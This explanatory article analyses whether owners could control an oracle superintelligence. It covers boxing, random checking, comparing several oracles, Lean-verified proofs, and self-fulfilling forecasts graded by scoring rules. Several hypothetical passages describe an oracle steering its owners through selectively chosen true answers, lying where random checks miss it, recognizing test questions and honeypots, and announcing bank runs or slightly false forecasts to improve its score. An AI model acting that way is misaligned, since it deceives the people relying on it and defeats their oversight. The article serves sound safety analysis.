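# Control of an oracle superintelligence by its owners

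## What an oracle superintelligence is and what its owners would have to control

An oracle superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking and acts on the world only by answering questions. Its users might ask it to prove a theorem, identify the cause of a disease, or predict what would happen if a central bank raised interest rates. Writers on AI safety have discussed such systems since the 2000s as a more cautious alternative to machines that act on their own, because people would still decide what to do with each answer. The proposal raises the technical question of whether an oracle's owners could control it, and the political question of whether anyone could restrain those owners.

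The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary in this area, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This breadth makes the definition hard to meet. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, and a program that predicts how proteins fold outdoes biochemists at that task, but neither can draft a treaty. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such narrow systems "savants".

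*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". (In computability theory, the word has an older, separate meaning, an imaginary black box that solves a given problem in a single step.) No physical machine meets the 2012 definition literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a working computer moves electrons and spins disks, and that these motions pull very slightly on everything outside the room. The definition therefore has to refer only to the kinds of influence people care about, and somebody has to specify those kinds in terms a machine can follow.

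In a message to the SL4 mailing list titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) sketched possible instructions for an oracle. The system should find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print the result on ten pages. Such limits are meant to keep the system from converting more and more of its surroundings into computing hardware to get a slightly better answer. Yudkowsky thought that stating the limits so that the machine would interpret them as its programmers did was itself a large unsolved problem, though he did not deny that someone could build an oracle.

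### Where the idea came from

The idea of an oracle superintelligence is older than the name. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Good (1962) expected machines that would take over the hardest problems of science and also make "useful political and economic suggestions". He thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978. Three years after that essay, he wrote his best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote it almost always drop the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine that met this condition would be acting as an oracle, because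 it would be answering its owners' questions about how to control it.

The reference pages of LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the later debate, credit Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI". When another member of the SL4 list described the oracle as Bostrom's preferred option, Bostrom answered that this might be too strong. The idea attracted him because answering questions under a few simple constraints seemed an easier goal to specify than remaking the world as humanity would wish it. People could also consult the oracle about the next step before building anything more ambitious.

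*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, sharpens that argument. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acted by itself, and each set of values would need a very long description. All of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a good reason to think that an oracle is easier to specify, but the agreement doesn't cover what each group would then ask it.

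### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Chapter 10 of Bostrom's book compares the oracle with three other types of system. The comparison relies on the notion of an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in order to reach goals. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues open-ended goals in the world without waiting for commands. A *tool* is a system that its designers did not intend to pursue goals, such as a route planner that scores the possible routes and displays the best. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter by the researcher Katja Grace, arranges the types by goal-directedness (how far a system acts on a set of preferences) and oversight (how much say people keep in what it does). Sovereigns combine strong goals with little oversight. Oracles have a great deal of oversight, but Bostrom allows that an oracle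 could be either a tool or a full agent whose only available actions are answers. The *Oracle* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie.

The types differ less in power than their names suggest. A genie ordered only to answer questions is an oracle, and an oracle can achieve what a genie does if people faithfully build its blueprints. Bostrom concludes that each type could more or less emulate the others, so choosing among them means choosing an approach to control. A project that intends to confine its system tightly has a practical reason to prefer an oracle to a genie. It gains little by letting the system act, and people can at least look at blueprints before they build anything.

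Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligent oracle could be a mere tool. To find an answer that nobody else could, a system has to plan what to learn, decide which lines of thought to pursue and pick one reply out of a vast number of possible ones, and Yudkowsky counts that much directed search as having a goal. LessWrong's summary adds that a system with the goal of correct beliefs would reach it more reliably with more computing power, and so would have a reason to acquire more. That conclusion also assumes that the system searches over ways of changing the world outside it. A chess program searches hard for good moves but doesn't try to acquire a faster processor, because it searches only over moves on a board. The disagreement is about whether an oracle could search over answers in the same contained way while reasoning, far better than people do, about the world that contains it. In *A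 taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Muehlhauser (2012) took the pessimistic view and argued that many of the proposed designs for advisors, question-answerers and predictors are either unsafe or as hard to make safe as an AI that fully shares human values.

A chatbot that can search the web looks like an oracle but strictly is not one. Each search sends text the chatbot wrote to computers its owners do not run, and opening some web addresses triggers an event, such as a vote in a poll or the confirmation of an order. The same chatbot would qualify if it worked from a stored copy of the web. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, which would make an oracle an agent with a narrow channel.

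A system that writes programs for its user to run is harder to classify. It technically meets the definition of an oracle, since a program is an answer to a request. It serves as an oracle if the user reads and understands each program before running it, but if the user runs programs unread, the system is in effect acting through the user's computer, as a genie would. A short script that repeatedly requests the next step from the system and executes the reply turns the same software into something close to a sovereign. Whether a system is an oracle therefore depends on the whole setup, including the people who use it, and owners in a hurry could turn an oracle into something else without changing its software.

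A weather model does not pose this problem. It answers questions about the future, pursues no goals and affects the world only through its forecasts, so it is an oracle in the same modest sense in which Bostrom counts a calculator as one. But it is not a superintelligence, because its ability is confined to a narrow domain. Its owners can also find its errors within days by comparing its forecasts with the actual weather, which the owners of a general oracle often could not do with its answers.

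The AI systems of late 2026 resemble an oracle in that they solve open mathematical problems on request. But companies mostly build and sell them as agents, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes programmers who are beginning to hand over authority to systems that pursue complex goals independently. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents, so a developer who wanted an oracle would probably have to give up a more profitable product.

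### Predictions and problems

An oracle's risks depend partly on what people ask it. It helps to separate *predictions* ("what would happen if …?") from *problems* ("how can we achieve …?"). A government that fears a bank run could ask what would happen if it guaranteed every deposit, or how to prevent the run.

Posing a problem to an oracle is generally riskier than asking it for a prediction, as the banking case shows. A government that asks for a prediction has already chosen the action, whereas one that poses a problem describes only the result it wants and lets the oracle choose from every action that might work. Such descriptions leave out most of what people take for granted. For example, closing all the banks permanently would meet a request to prevent a bank run. A superintelligent plan might also work for reasons that no official can follow, so officials would have to carry it out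 on trust. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering on the SL4 list in 2005, made a similar complaint, that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it optimise reality as far as it can, with the asker as intermediary.

The distinction between asking for a prediction and posing a problem is not sharp. "What would the wisest adviser tell us to do?" is worded as a request for a prediction but in effect asks the oracle to solve a problem. Conversely, a government could ask for predictions about fifty different policies and choose among them itself. That takes longer and may miss the best policy, but a person thought of each option on the list. Predictions also carry their own dangers, since an answer can change what its readers do.

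### Owners and their four abilities

The owners of an oracle are the people who decide, by law or in fact, which questions go to it and who sees the answers. The people with the legal right to decide may not be the ones who do. Founders may hold the controlling votes in a company even if other shareholders own most of it and never use the oracle. An engineer with the right password could question the oracle without owning any of the company. A state might pay for the oracle from the start, or take it over later by ordering a company to hand over access. In a 2005 message, Bostrom mentions the Pentagon, the United Nations and SIAI, a small research charity, as groups that might control the first general AI, and adds that those able to question an oracle "would be in a very powerful position".

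The owners' control over the oracle itself consists of being able to get true answers from it, limit its influence, correct it and switch it off. They may have some of these abilities but not others.

Ensuring that an oracle's answers are true is much harder in some subjects than in others. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats mathematical software as a kind of oracle. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a separate and much simpler program can check a formal proof line by line. Arbital describes an oracle that would only report whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Its makers might well get it to do so safely, but the entry identifies no way to save the world with it. More useful questions tend to have answers that are harder to check. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to test, and nobody can test an answer about what would have followed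 from a policy that the owners then rejected.

Limiting influence means confining the hardware and narrowing the output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses allowing only three replies, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would clearly make the oracle less useful. Correction means changing the system when it goes wrong, so its owners first have to notice that its decisions are bad. Owners who cannot tell true answers from false ones will not know when to start. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 13*, regards correction as ordinary engineering and expects people to change an AI's algorithms if they dislike its decisions. He may be right about decisions that people can recognize as bad.

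Switching off seems the simplest of the four, but it depends on the owners being willing to do it. Wilks (2019) recalls in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that Alan Turing wrote in 1951 of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Brian Clegg made the same point in a review of Bostrom's book, adding that people could shut down the power station if they had to. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy that its owners would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

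### Two agency problems

Any owner who does not build the oracle personally has to rely on somebody who does. Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them, and the agent has different interests and knows more about the work. John Danaher, in a commentary on Bostrom for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent will not have to live in the one they choose.

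Bostrom sees two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsors who pay for the project and the engineers who build the system. This is an old problem with familiar remedies. Companies, for instance, audit their managers and pay them partly in shares so that they profit when the shareholders do. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the project and the system it creates. The familiar remedies fail here because shares would not motivate a machine, and observing it proves little, since a system with its own aims might behave well only while it was being tested.

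The owners of an oracle would have to control both the oracle and the engineers who build and run it. Suppose an investor pays for an oracle to forecast crop failures. The engineers are honest and audited, and they pass on every answer unaltered. But they trained the oracle by rewarding answers that human reviewers found convincing, and it has become convincing even when it is wrong. The investor has controlled the engineers but not the oracle. Now suppose instead that the oracle answers truthfully to anyone who uses it. One engineer asks it every night which grain prices will rise, trades on the answer and deletes the record. The oracle is working as it should, but the engineer is cheating the investor.

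Both of Bostrom's problems are internal to the project. The investor could solve both and still learn of a famine months ahead and buy up the grain. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes *direct alignment*, which concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, which concerns its effects on larger groups and on society, including costs the operator imposes on others. Better engineering helps mainly with direct alignment. Social alignment typically fails because what an individual wants conflicts with what a group wants. Korinek and Balwit look to governance to address these conflicts by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and writing new ones for the systems themselves.

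## How a system that only answers questions could steer its owners

An oracle with no robots and no network connection could still change the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose an energy minister asks one how to lower electricity prices. Several policies would work about equally well, and the oracle recommends the one that puts the most generating capacity beside its own data centre. Prices fall as predicted and every sentence of the answer is true, but the oracle has chosen where the power stations go.

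The general argument runs as follows:

1. An oracle's answers change what people do.
2. An oracle with preferences about the world would choose its answers for their effects on the world.
3. Its owners cannot check most of the answers worth asking for.
4. So an oracle with such preferences could steer owners who act on its answers.

Steering people here means moving their decisions towards an outcome they did not choose and might have rejected if they had understood it. A system has a preference if its choices reliably favour some outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything.

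### Objections to the premises

A government that buys an oracle to make better decisions has more reason to follow its advice each time that advice turns out better than the civil servants'. The minister could still side with the civil servants, and governments often do ignore expert advice. But owners who ignored every answer to avoid being steered would gain nothing from buying the oracle.

The argument applies only if the oracle has preferences about what happens after it answers, and critics reasonably ask why it would. No engineer would deliberately build an oracle that favours power stations, and a system that had learned only to answer accurately might be indifferent to what happened next. The usual reply is that training could produce such preferences unintentionally. If developers rewarded the oracle for every correct answer, it would collect more reward when its owners gave it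 more computing power or asked it easier questions, so it could gain by giving answers that nudged them to do either. The weakest point in the argument is that the existence of this incentive doesn't show that training would produce a system that looks for such gains. Several designs aim to prevent steering by removing anything the oracle could gain from the effects of its answers.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve. This is a good objection to the premise that owners can't check an oracle's answers in some subjects, especially mathematics, but it looks weaker elsewhere. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* raises the possibility of answers that are hard to verify and that advance an intricate plan without the user's knowledge. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle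 AI* adds the case of brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside. Owners can test whether a new battery holds its charge, but they would have trouble testing for a fault that appears only in its tenth year.

Someone could accept all three premises and still not be alarmed by the conclusion. Estate agents and stockbrokers have aims of their own, and most of their clients are better off for using them. But a client can compare brokers, sue a dishonest one, and form a fair idea of what a broker might be trying to do. These protections would be much weaker against a system that reasons far better than any expert a court could call.

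### Why a stronger box does not help

An oracle's owners can make the physical precautions against it as heavy as they like. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a shielded cage inside a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. Crude barriers like these are worth having, because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light but could not break through a wall. These barriers would have made no difference in the minister's case, because the answer left the bunker by the permitted route and the minister's own staff acted on it. In role-played versions of the situation, with ten dollars at stake, Yudkowsky played the confined AI and talked the gatekeeper into releasing it in three of five attempts.

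Resetting the oracle after every question disrupts plans that depend on remembering earlier conversations, but it leaves the system's preferences unchanged. An oracle that favoured more computing power before a reset will still favour it afterwards, so a hundred separate answers could all be biased towards it without any memory linking them.

Restricting an oracle to short answers does not prevent this kind of steering either. For example, the owners of a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers, might ask whether a new reactor is safe. The oracle could work out that it is, but answers "undetermined". The owners might then abandon the reactor, spend another year on tests, or supply more data and computing power. If the oracle favours any of these outcomes, it has steered its owners towards it without asserting anything about the reactor. A later proof that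 the reactor is safe would refute a false "no", but it would not show that the oracle knew this when it answered "undetermined".

Some owners would be easier to steer than others. Those racing a rival have the least time to check the oracle's answers, and each check they skip increases the range of misleading answers they would miss. Owners who want power are already disposed to believe that their oracle needs more resources and fewer restrictions. They also tend to ask for large plans that are hard to undo, and they keep those plans secret from people who might notice something wrong. A public vote on which questions to ask would make such secrecy harder. Good intentions are not much protection, though. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease, and could argue that granting it more freedom was the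 moral thing to do.

### Narrow questions and plans that people can undo

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, proposes several remedies that apply to the questions and answers instead of the hardware. One is to keep questions narrow. "At what temperature does this alloy melt?" has one correct answer, so an oracle that answers truthfully cannot use its choice of answer to favour one outcome over another. "What should we build the bridge from?" has many acceptable answers, and the oracle can pick among them for its own reasons. Narrow questions leave most of the thinking to the owners, who must already know that the melting point matters, whereas a superintelligence would be most useful to people who did not yet know what to ask.

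They also recommend preferring solutions that people can understand and reverse. The minister could try the electricity policy in one region for two years before extending it. This guards well against plans that go wrong quickly and visibly, but less well against the poison pill, which may stay hidden until the trial is over. Some decisions, such as going to war, also have no reversible version.

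Requiring a solution that people understand helps if they understand how it actually works. But an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, like the answers of the crop-forecasting oracle whose training rewarded it for convincing its reviewers. Engineers can judge an argument better if they rebuild it themselves from premises they can test than if they only read it and agree.

### Checking answers at random

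Owners could also test a sample of the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. The owners must choose the sample at random after the oracle has answered, because it might recognize special test questions and behave well only on those. For the same reason, the paper argues against relying on "honey-pots", forbidden prizes that the owners leave within reach to see whether the system will take them. These might expose a system early in its development, but a superintelligence would recognize the test.

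The paper calls the result of random checking a "pretty good estimate" of trustworthiness but gives no number. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, provides one. If a fraction *p* of the answers is false, the chance that a thousand random checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A thousand clean checks therefore bound the error rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence, however many questions the owners have asked. That is an impressive record for an adviser, but it still allows about 300 false answers in every 100,000, and the owners would not know which ones they are.

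Random checking is good at exposing an oracle that is often wrong, but it is likely to miss a few deliberate lies. If the owners check 1,000 of 100,000 answers at random, a single lie has a 99% chance of escaping, even if it concerns a question that decides a war. Ten lies would all escape about 90% of the time, and the oracle would have to tell roughly 300 before its chance of escaping detection altogether fell to 5%.

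The prospect of getting caught might still deter the oracle, as the paper suggests. But with the same figures, lying would benefit the oracle on average unless the penalty is at least 99 times the gain, and a sufficiently successful lie could leave the owners unable to impose any penalty.

Owners could improve on this by checking every important answer and sampling only the rest, and they should do so where they can. At one week of expert work per check, a thousand checks would take about twenty working years. The more serious limit is that the method covers only questions people could have solved anyway. A clean record on those questions is evidence about harder ones only if the oracle cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a superintelligence would probably understand human abilities well enough to do so. Checkers looking for false statements would also have passed the minister's answer,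 because it contained none.

### Asking several oracles the same thing

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest putting questions that nobody can check directly to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if all of them tell the same one. Because there are many possible lies and only one truth, the oracles are most likely to agree on the truth. The method is most convincing when the oracles differ greatly and none of them knows what the others prefer.

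Comparing the answers of several oracles is a better check on lying when there are many possible answers. If the answer is a probability to three decimal places, there are about a thousand possible replies, and two oracles that lied at random would hardly ever match. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two lying oracles would agree automatically. Owners who shorten the answers for safety therefore lose much of the benefit of comparing them. Allowing "undetermined" as an answer is worse still, because it is an obvious choice for an oracle avoiding the truth, and several could settle on it without communicating.

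Real oracles might not differ much from one another. Companies train their systems on much the same text by similar methods, so the systems could share mistakes. Almost any system that had preferences might also find more computing power useful. Comparing answers also works only if the question has one right answer. If the minister asked five honest oracles for the best way to reduce electricity prices, they might propose five good policies, and the minister would learn little from the disagreement. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* itself concludes that checks of this sort are "probably too uncertain to rely on", and describes work on the oracle's motivations as more promising.

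### What machine-checked proofs change

In mathematics, owners sometimes don't need to judge the oracle's character. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way use a program called Lean, whose core checker is called the kernel. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read them all to find out whether each one follows.

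The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month later is a good test of how little trust an owner needs. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three of the variables. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) time, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

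On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced algorithm, with a proof that it needs only about 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps. This exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false. The paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Two days later the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended claim. Neither his check nor the machine check of the proof depended on the preferences, if any, of the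 system that found it.

People came to understand the proofs afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

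The person who reads the formal statement has the harder job. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can easily spot that slip, but the formal statement of one recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

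Those mismatches were accidental or harmless, but a mismatch can also be deliberate. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) contains a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It uses a form of subtraction that returns zero whenever the true result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six versions of the proof checker correctly accepted the statement, because it was true as written. An owner can block this trick by writing the formal statement before consulting the oracle, so that the oracle supplies only the proof.

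The checker also has to be sound. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also got past a slightly outdated version of a second, independently written checker through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the report. Using several checkers is the same remedy as asking several oracles, and here it failed because two different programs accepted the same falsehood. Still, checkers are much better suited to this remedy than oracles are, because they are small, their source code is open, and people can prove things about them. By October, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean came with four additional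 checkers, one of which has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent.

A sound check of the right statement establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof, so the successful check did not test the argument they had supplied. A check also does not show that a theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. An oracle could still influence what mathematicians worked on next by choosing which true theorems to report.

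### Advice that no program can check

The method also works for some problems outside pure mathematics. Engineers already use proof assistants to verify critical software and hardware, so the owners of an oracle could ask for a program together with a proof that it meets their specification. They could also ask for a timetable that satisfies a list of constraints, or for the factors of a large number, and check the answer with very simple software. In all these cases the owners can specify exactly, in advance, what counts as a correct answer.

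The energy minister cannot do this. To get a proof that a policy is the best one, the minister would first need a formal model of the economy and a formula for weighing lower prices against lost jobs or spoiled landscapes. Lean could then confirm that the policy is best in the model, but not that the model resembles the country. If the oracle helped to build the model, it could have steered the minister at that step instead. Observing the policy's results is a poor substitute for proof, because prices may fall because of the policy or because of a mild winter, and economists will disagree about which.

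Political advice is even harder to check, because the people it concerns respond to it and often have reasons to hide their intentions. Suppose a cabinet asks whether a neighbouring state will honour a ceasefire, and the oracle answers that it will not. The cabinet moves troops to the border, the neighbour takes this as a threat, and the fighting resumes. The answer now looks correct, but the cabinet cannot tell whether the oracle foresaw the war or caused it, or whether it would have answered differently if it had no preference between war and peace.

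## Predictions that change what they predict

The cabinet had difficulty with its ceasefire forecast because a prediction about people becomes part of the situation they respond to. The sociologist Robert Merton described this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), noting that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no influence on its orbit. His example was an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the invented bank fails after two days of queues.

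Merton reserved the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. For example, a central bank that expects high inflation will raise interest rates, and inflation may then stay low. Both are self-affecting predictions (called "performative" in technical papers), meaning that announcing them changes the chance that they come true. Even if an oracle's owners are the only people who read a forecast, their reaction can change the outcome.

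### When an announced forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that falsify it. If the forecaster tried to allow for their reaction, people would react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how two 1954 papers answered this argument, one by Herbert Simon on elections and the other *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani.

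Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point a published forecast is above 50%, the candidate loses a fifth of a point, because some supporters decide not to bother voting. Publishing a forecast of 52% would therefore lead to a result of 51.6%, making the forecast wrong, but a forecast of 51⅔% would be exactly right. This is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

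The 1954 papers showed that such a point exists under quite general conditions. For a single probability the reasoning is short:

1. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster announces, and *f*(*p*) the true probability once people have reacted.
2. If the forecaster announces 0, the true probability cannot be lower than that, so *f*(0) is at least 0.
3. If the forecaster announces 1, the true probability cannot be higher, so *f*(1) is at most 1.
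4. Suppose the reaction is continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the gap *f*(*p*) − *p* starts at or above zero and ends at or below it.
5. Without jumps, the gap must equal zero somewhere on the way, and there the announced probability is the true one.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

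A correct forecast may not exist if the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast. For example, a government might guarantee every deposit if the oracle puts the chance of a bank run above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. If the chance of a run is 5% with the guarantee and 80% without it, any forecast up to 50% is too low and any higher forecast is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data.

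The theorem also gives no method for finding the fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) says that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far people will believe the forecast. A human economist could hardly meet that requirement, but a superintelligence might come much closer.

The number of fixed points depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Fewer of them take a road when the forecast predicts more congestion there, so their curve falls and can cross the rising line *f*(*p*) = *p* only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each withdraws because the others might. Their curve rises, so it can cross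 the line several times, and each crossing is a forecast that would prove correct.

### Grading a forecaster

Developers who want an honest forecaster can train it with a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts under which reporting one's true expectation earns the best expected score. A common choice is the quadratic score. For a yes-or-no question, let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster pays a penalty of (*y* − *p*)², and a lower penalty is better. (Some papers define the score as 1 minus twice this penalty, which ranks forecasts in the same order.)

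If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. A weather forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for announcing 50% and 0.30 for announcing 100%. The forecaster cannot make the weather more predictable, so can minimize the expected penalty only by reporting honestly.

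This guarantee fails when the announcement affects *q*, because the forecaster can then also gain by making the event more predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly assumed neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Most work on scoring rules since then has kept this assumption.

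### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers decide on that basis whether to withdraw their money. An invented variant, with different numbers, shows what is at stake. Let the true chance of a run after an announcement of *p* be

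*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.99)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, so these are the fixed points. The table gives the quadratic penalty that an oracle would expect if its owners graded it after publishing its forecast.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4% | 0.0743 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 30% | 25.9% | 0.1934 |
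| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 75.2% | 0.1891 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 99.3% | 0.0068 |

At a fixed point the forecast matches the true probability, so the expected penalty comes only from the outcome's unpredictability and equals *p*(1 − *p*). Of the three correct forecasts, the one announcing the run gives the oracle its best score. Its expected penalty is about a ninth that of the correct forecast that leaves the bank probably safe.

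The scoring rule rewards certainty, not bank failures as such. If the calm fixed point were at 0.5% instead of 10%, the same oracle would score best by announcing calm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so calm and collapse tie with an expected penalty of 0.09. Choosing a different proper scoring rule would not remove the advantage of extreme predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest, whatever the rule.

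When several forecasts would each come true if published, whoever chooses the forecast also chooses which one comes true. The oracle makes that choice if it reports only one number, but its owners make it if the oracle lists all three. A finance minister would presumably publish the 10% forecast, while an investor who had bet against the bank would publish the 99% one, and either forecast would be accurate once published.

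Accuracy does not show whether the choice was good. Suppose one oracle announces a 99% chance of a run for each of a hundred such banks, and another announces 10% for each of a hundred similar ones. About 99 banks in the first group then suffer runs, compared with about 10 in the second. Both oracles are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they forecast, but anyone comparing their penalties would judge the first to be the better forecaster.

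Merton called this a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites events as proof of having been right all along. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they believed them to be strikebreakers. The excluded workers, short of other jobs, often had little choice but to break strikes, so the unionists' belief matched what they saw. A change of policy exposed the error, when strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. The owners of an oracle would likewise learn little about the calm future by checking its forecasts of the run.

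### Why the best-scoring forecast may be false

The last row of the table shows a worse problem for honesty, because a slightly false forecast earns a lower penalty than any of the correct ones. The announced chance is 100%, but the true chance after the announcement is 99.3%. The exaggeration makes the run more predictable, which lowers the penalty more than the inaccuracy raises it.

The same thing happens when there is only one fixed point, so the oracle has no choice of futures. Suppose an event's fixed point is 30%, and raising the announced chance by ten points raises the true chance by two. The honest forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. If the oracle announces about 23% instead, the true chance falls to about 29% and the expected penalty to 0.207. Readers would then underestimate the risk by more than five points.

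Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For a reaction *f* drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and linear reactions. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

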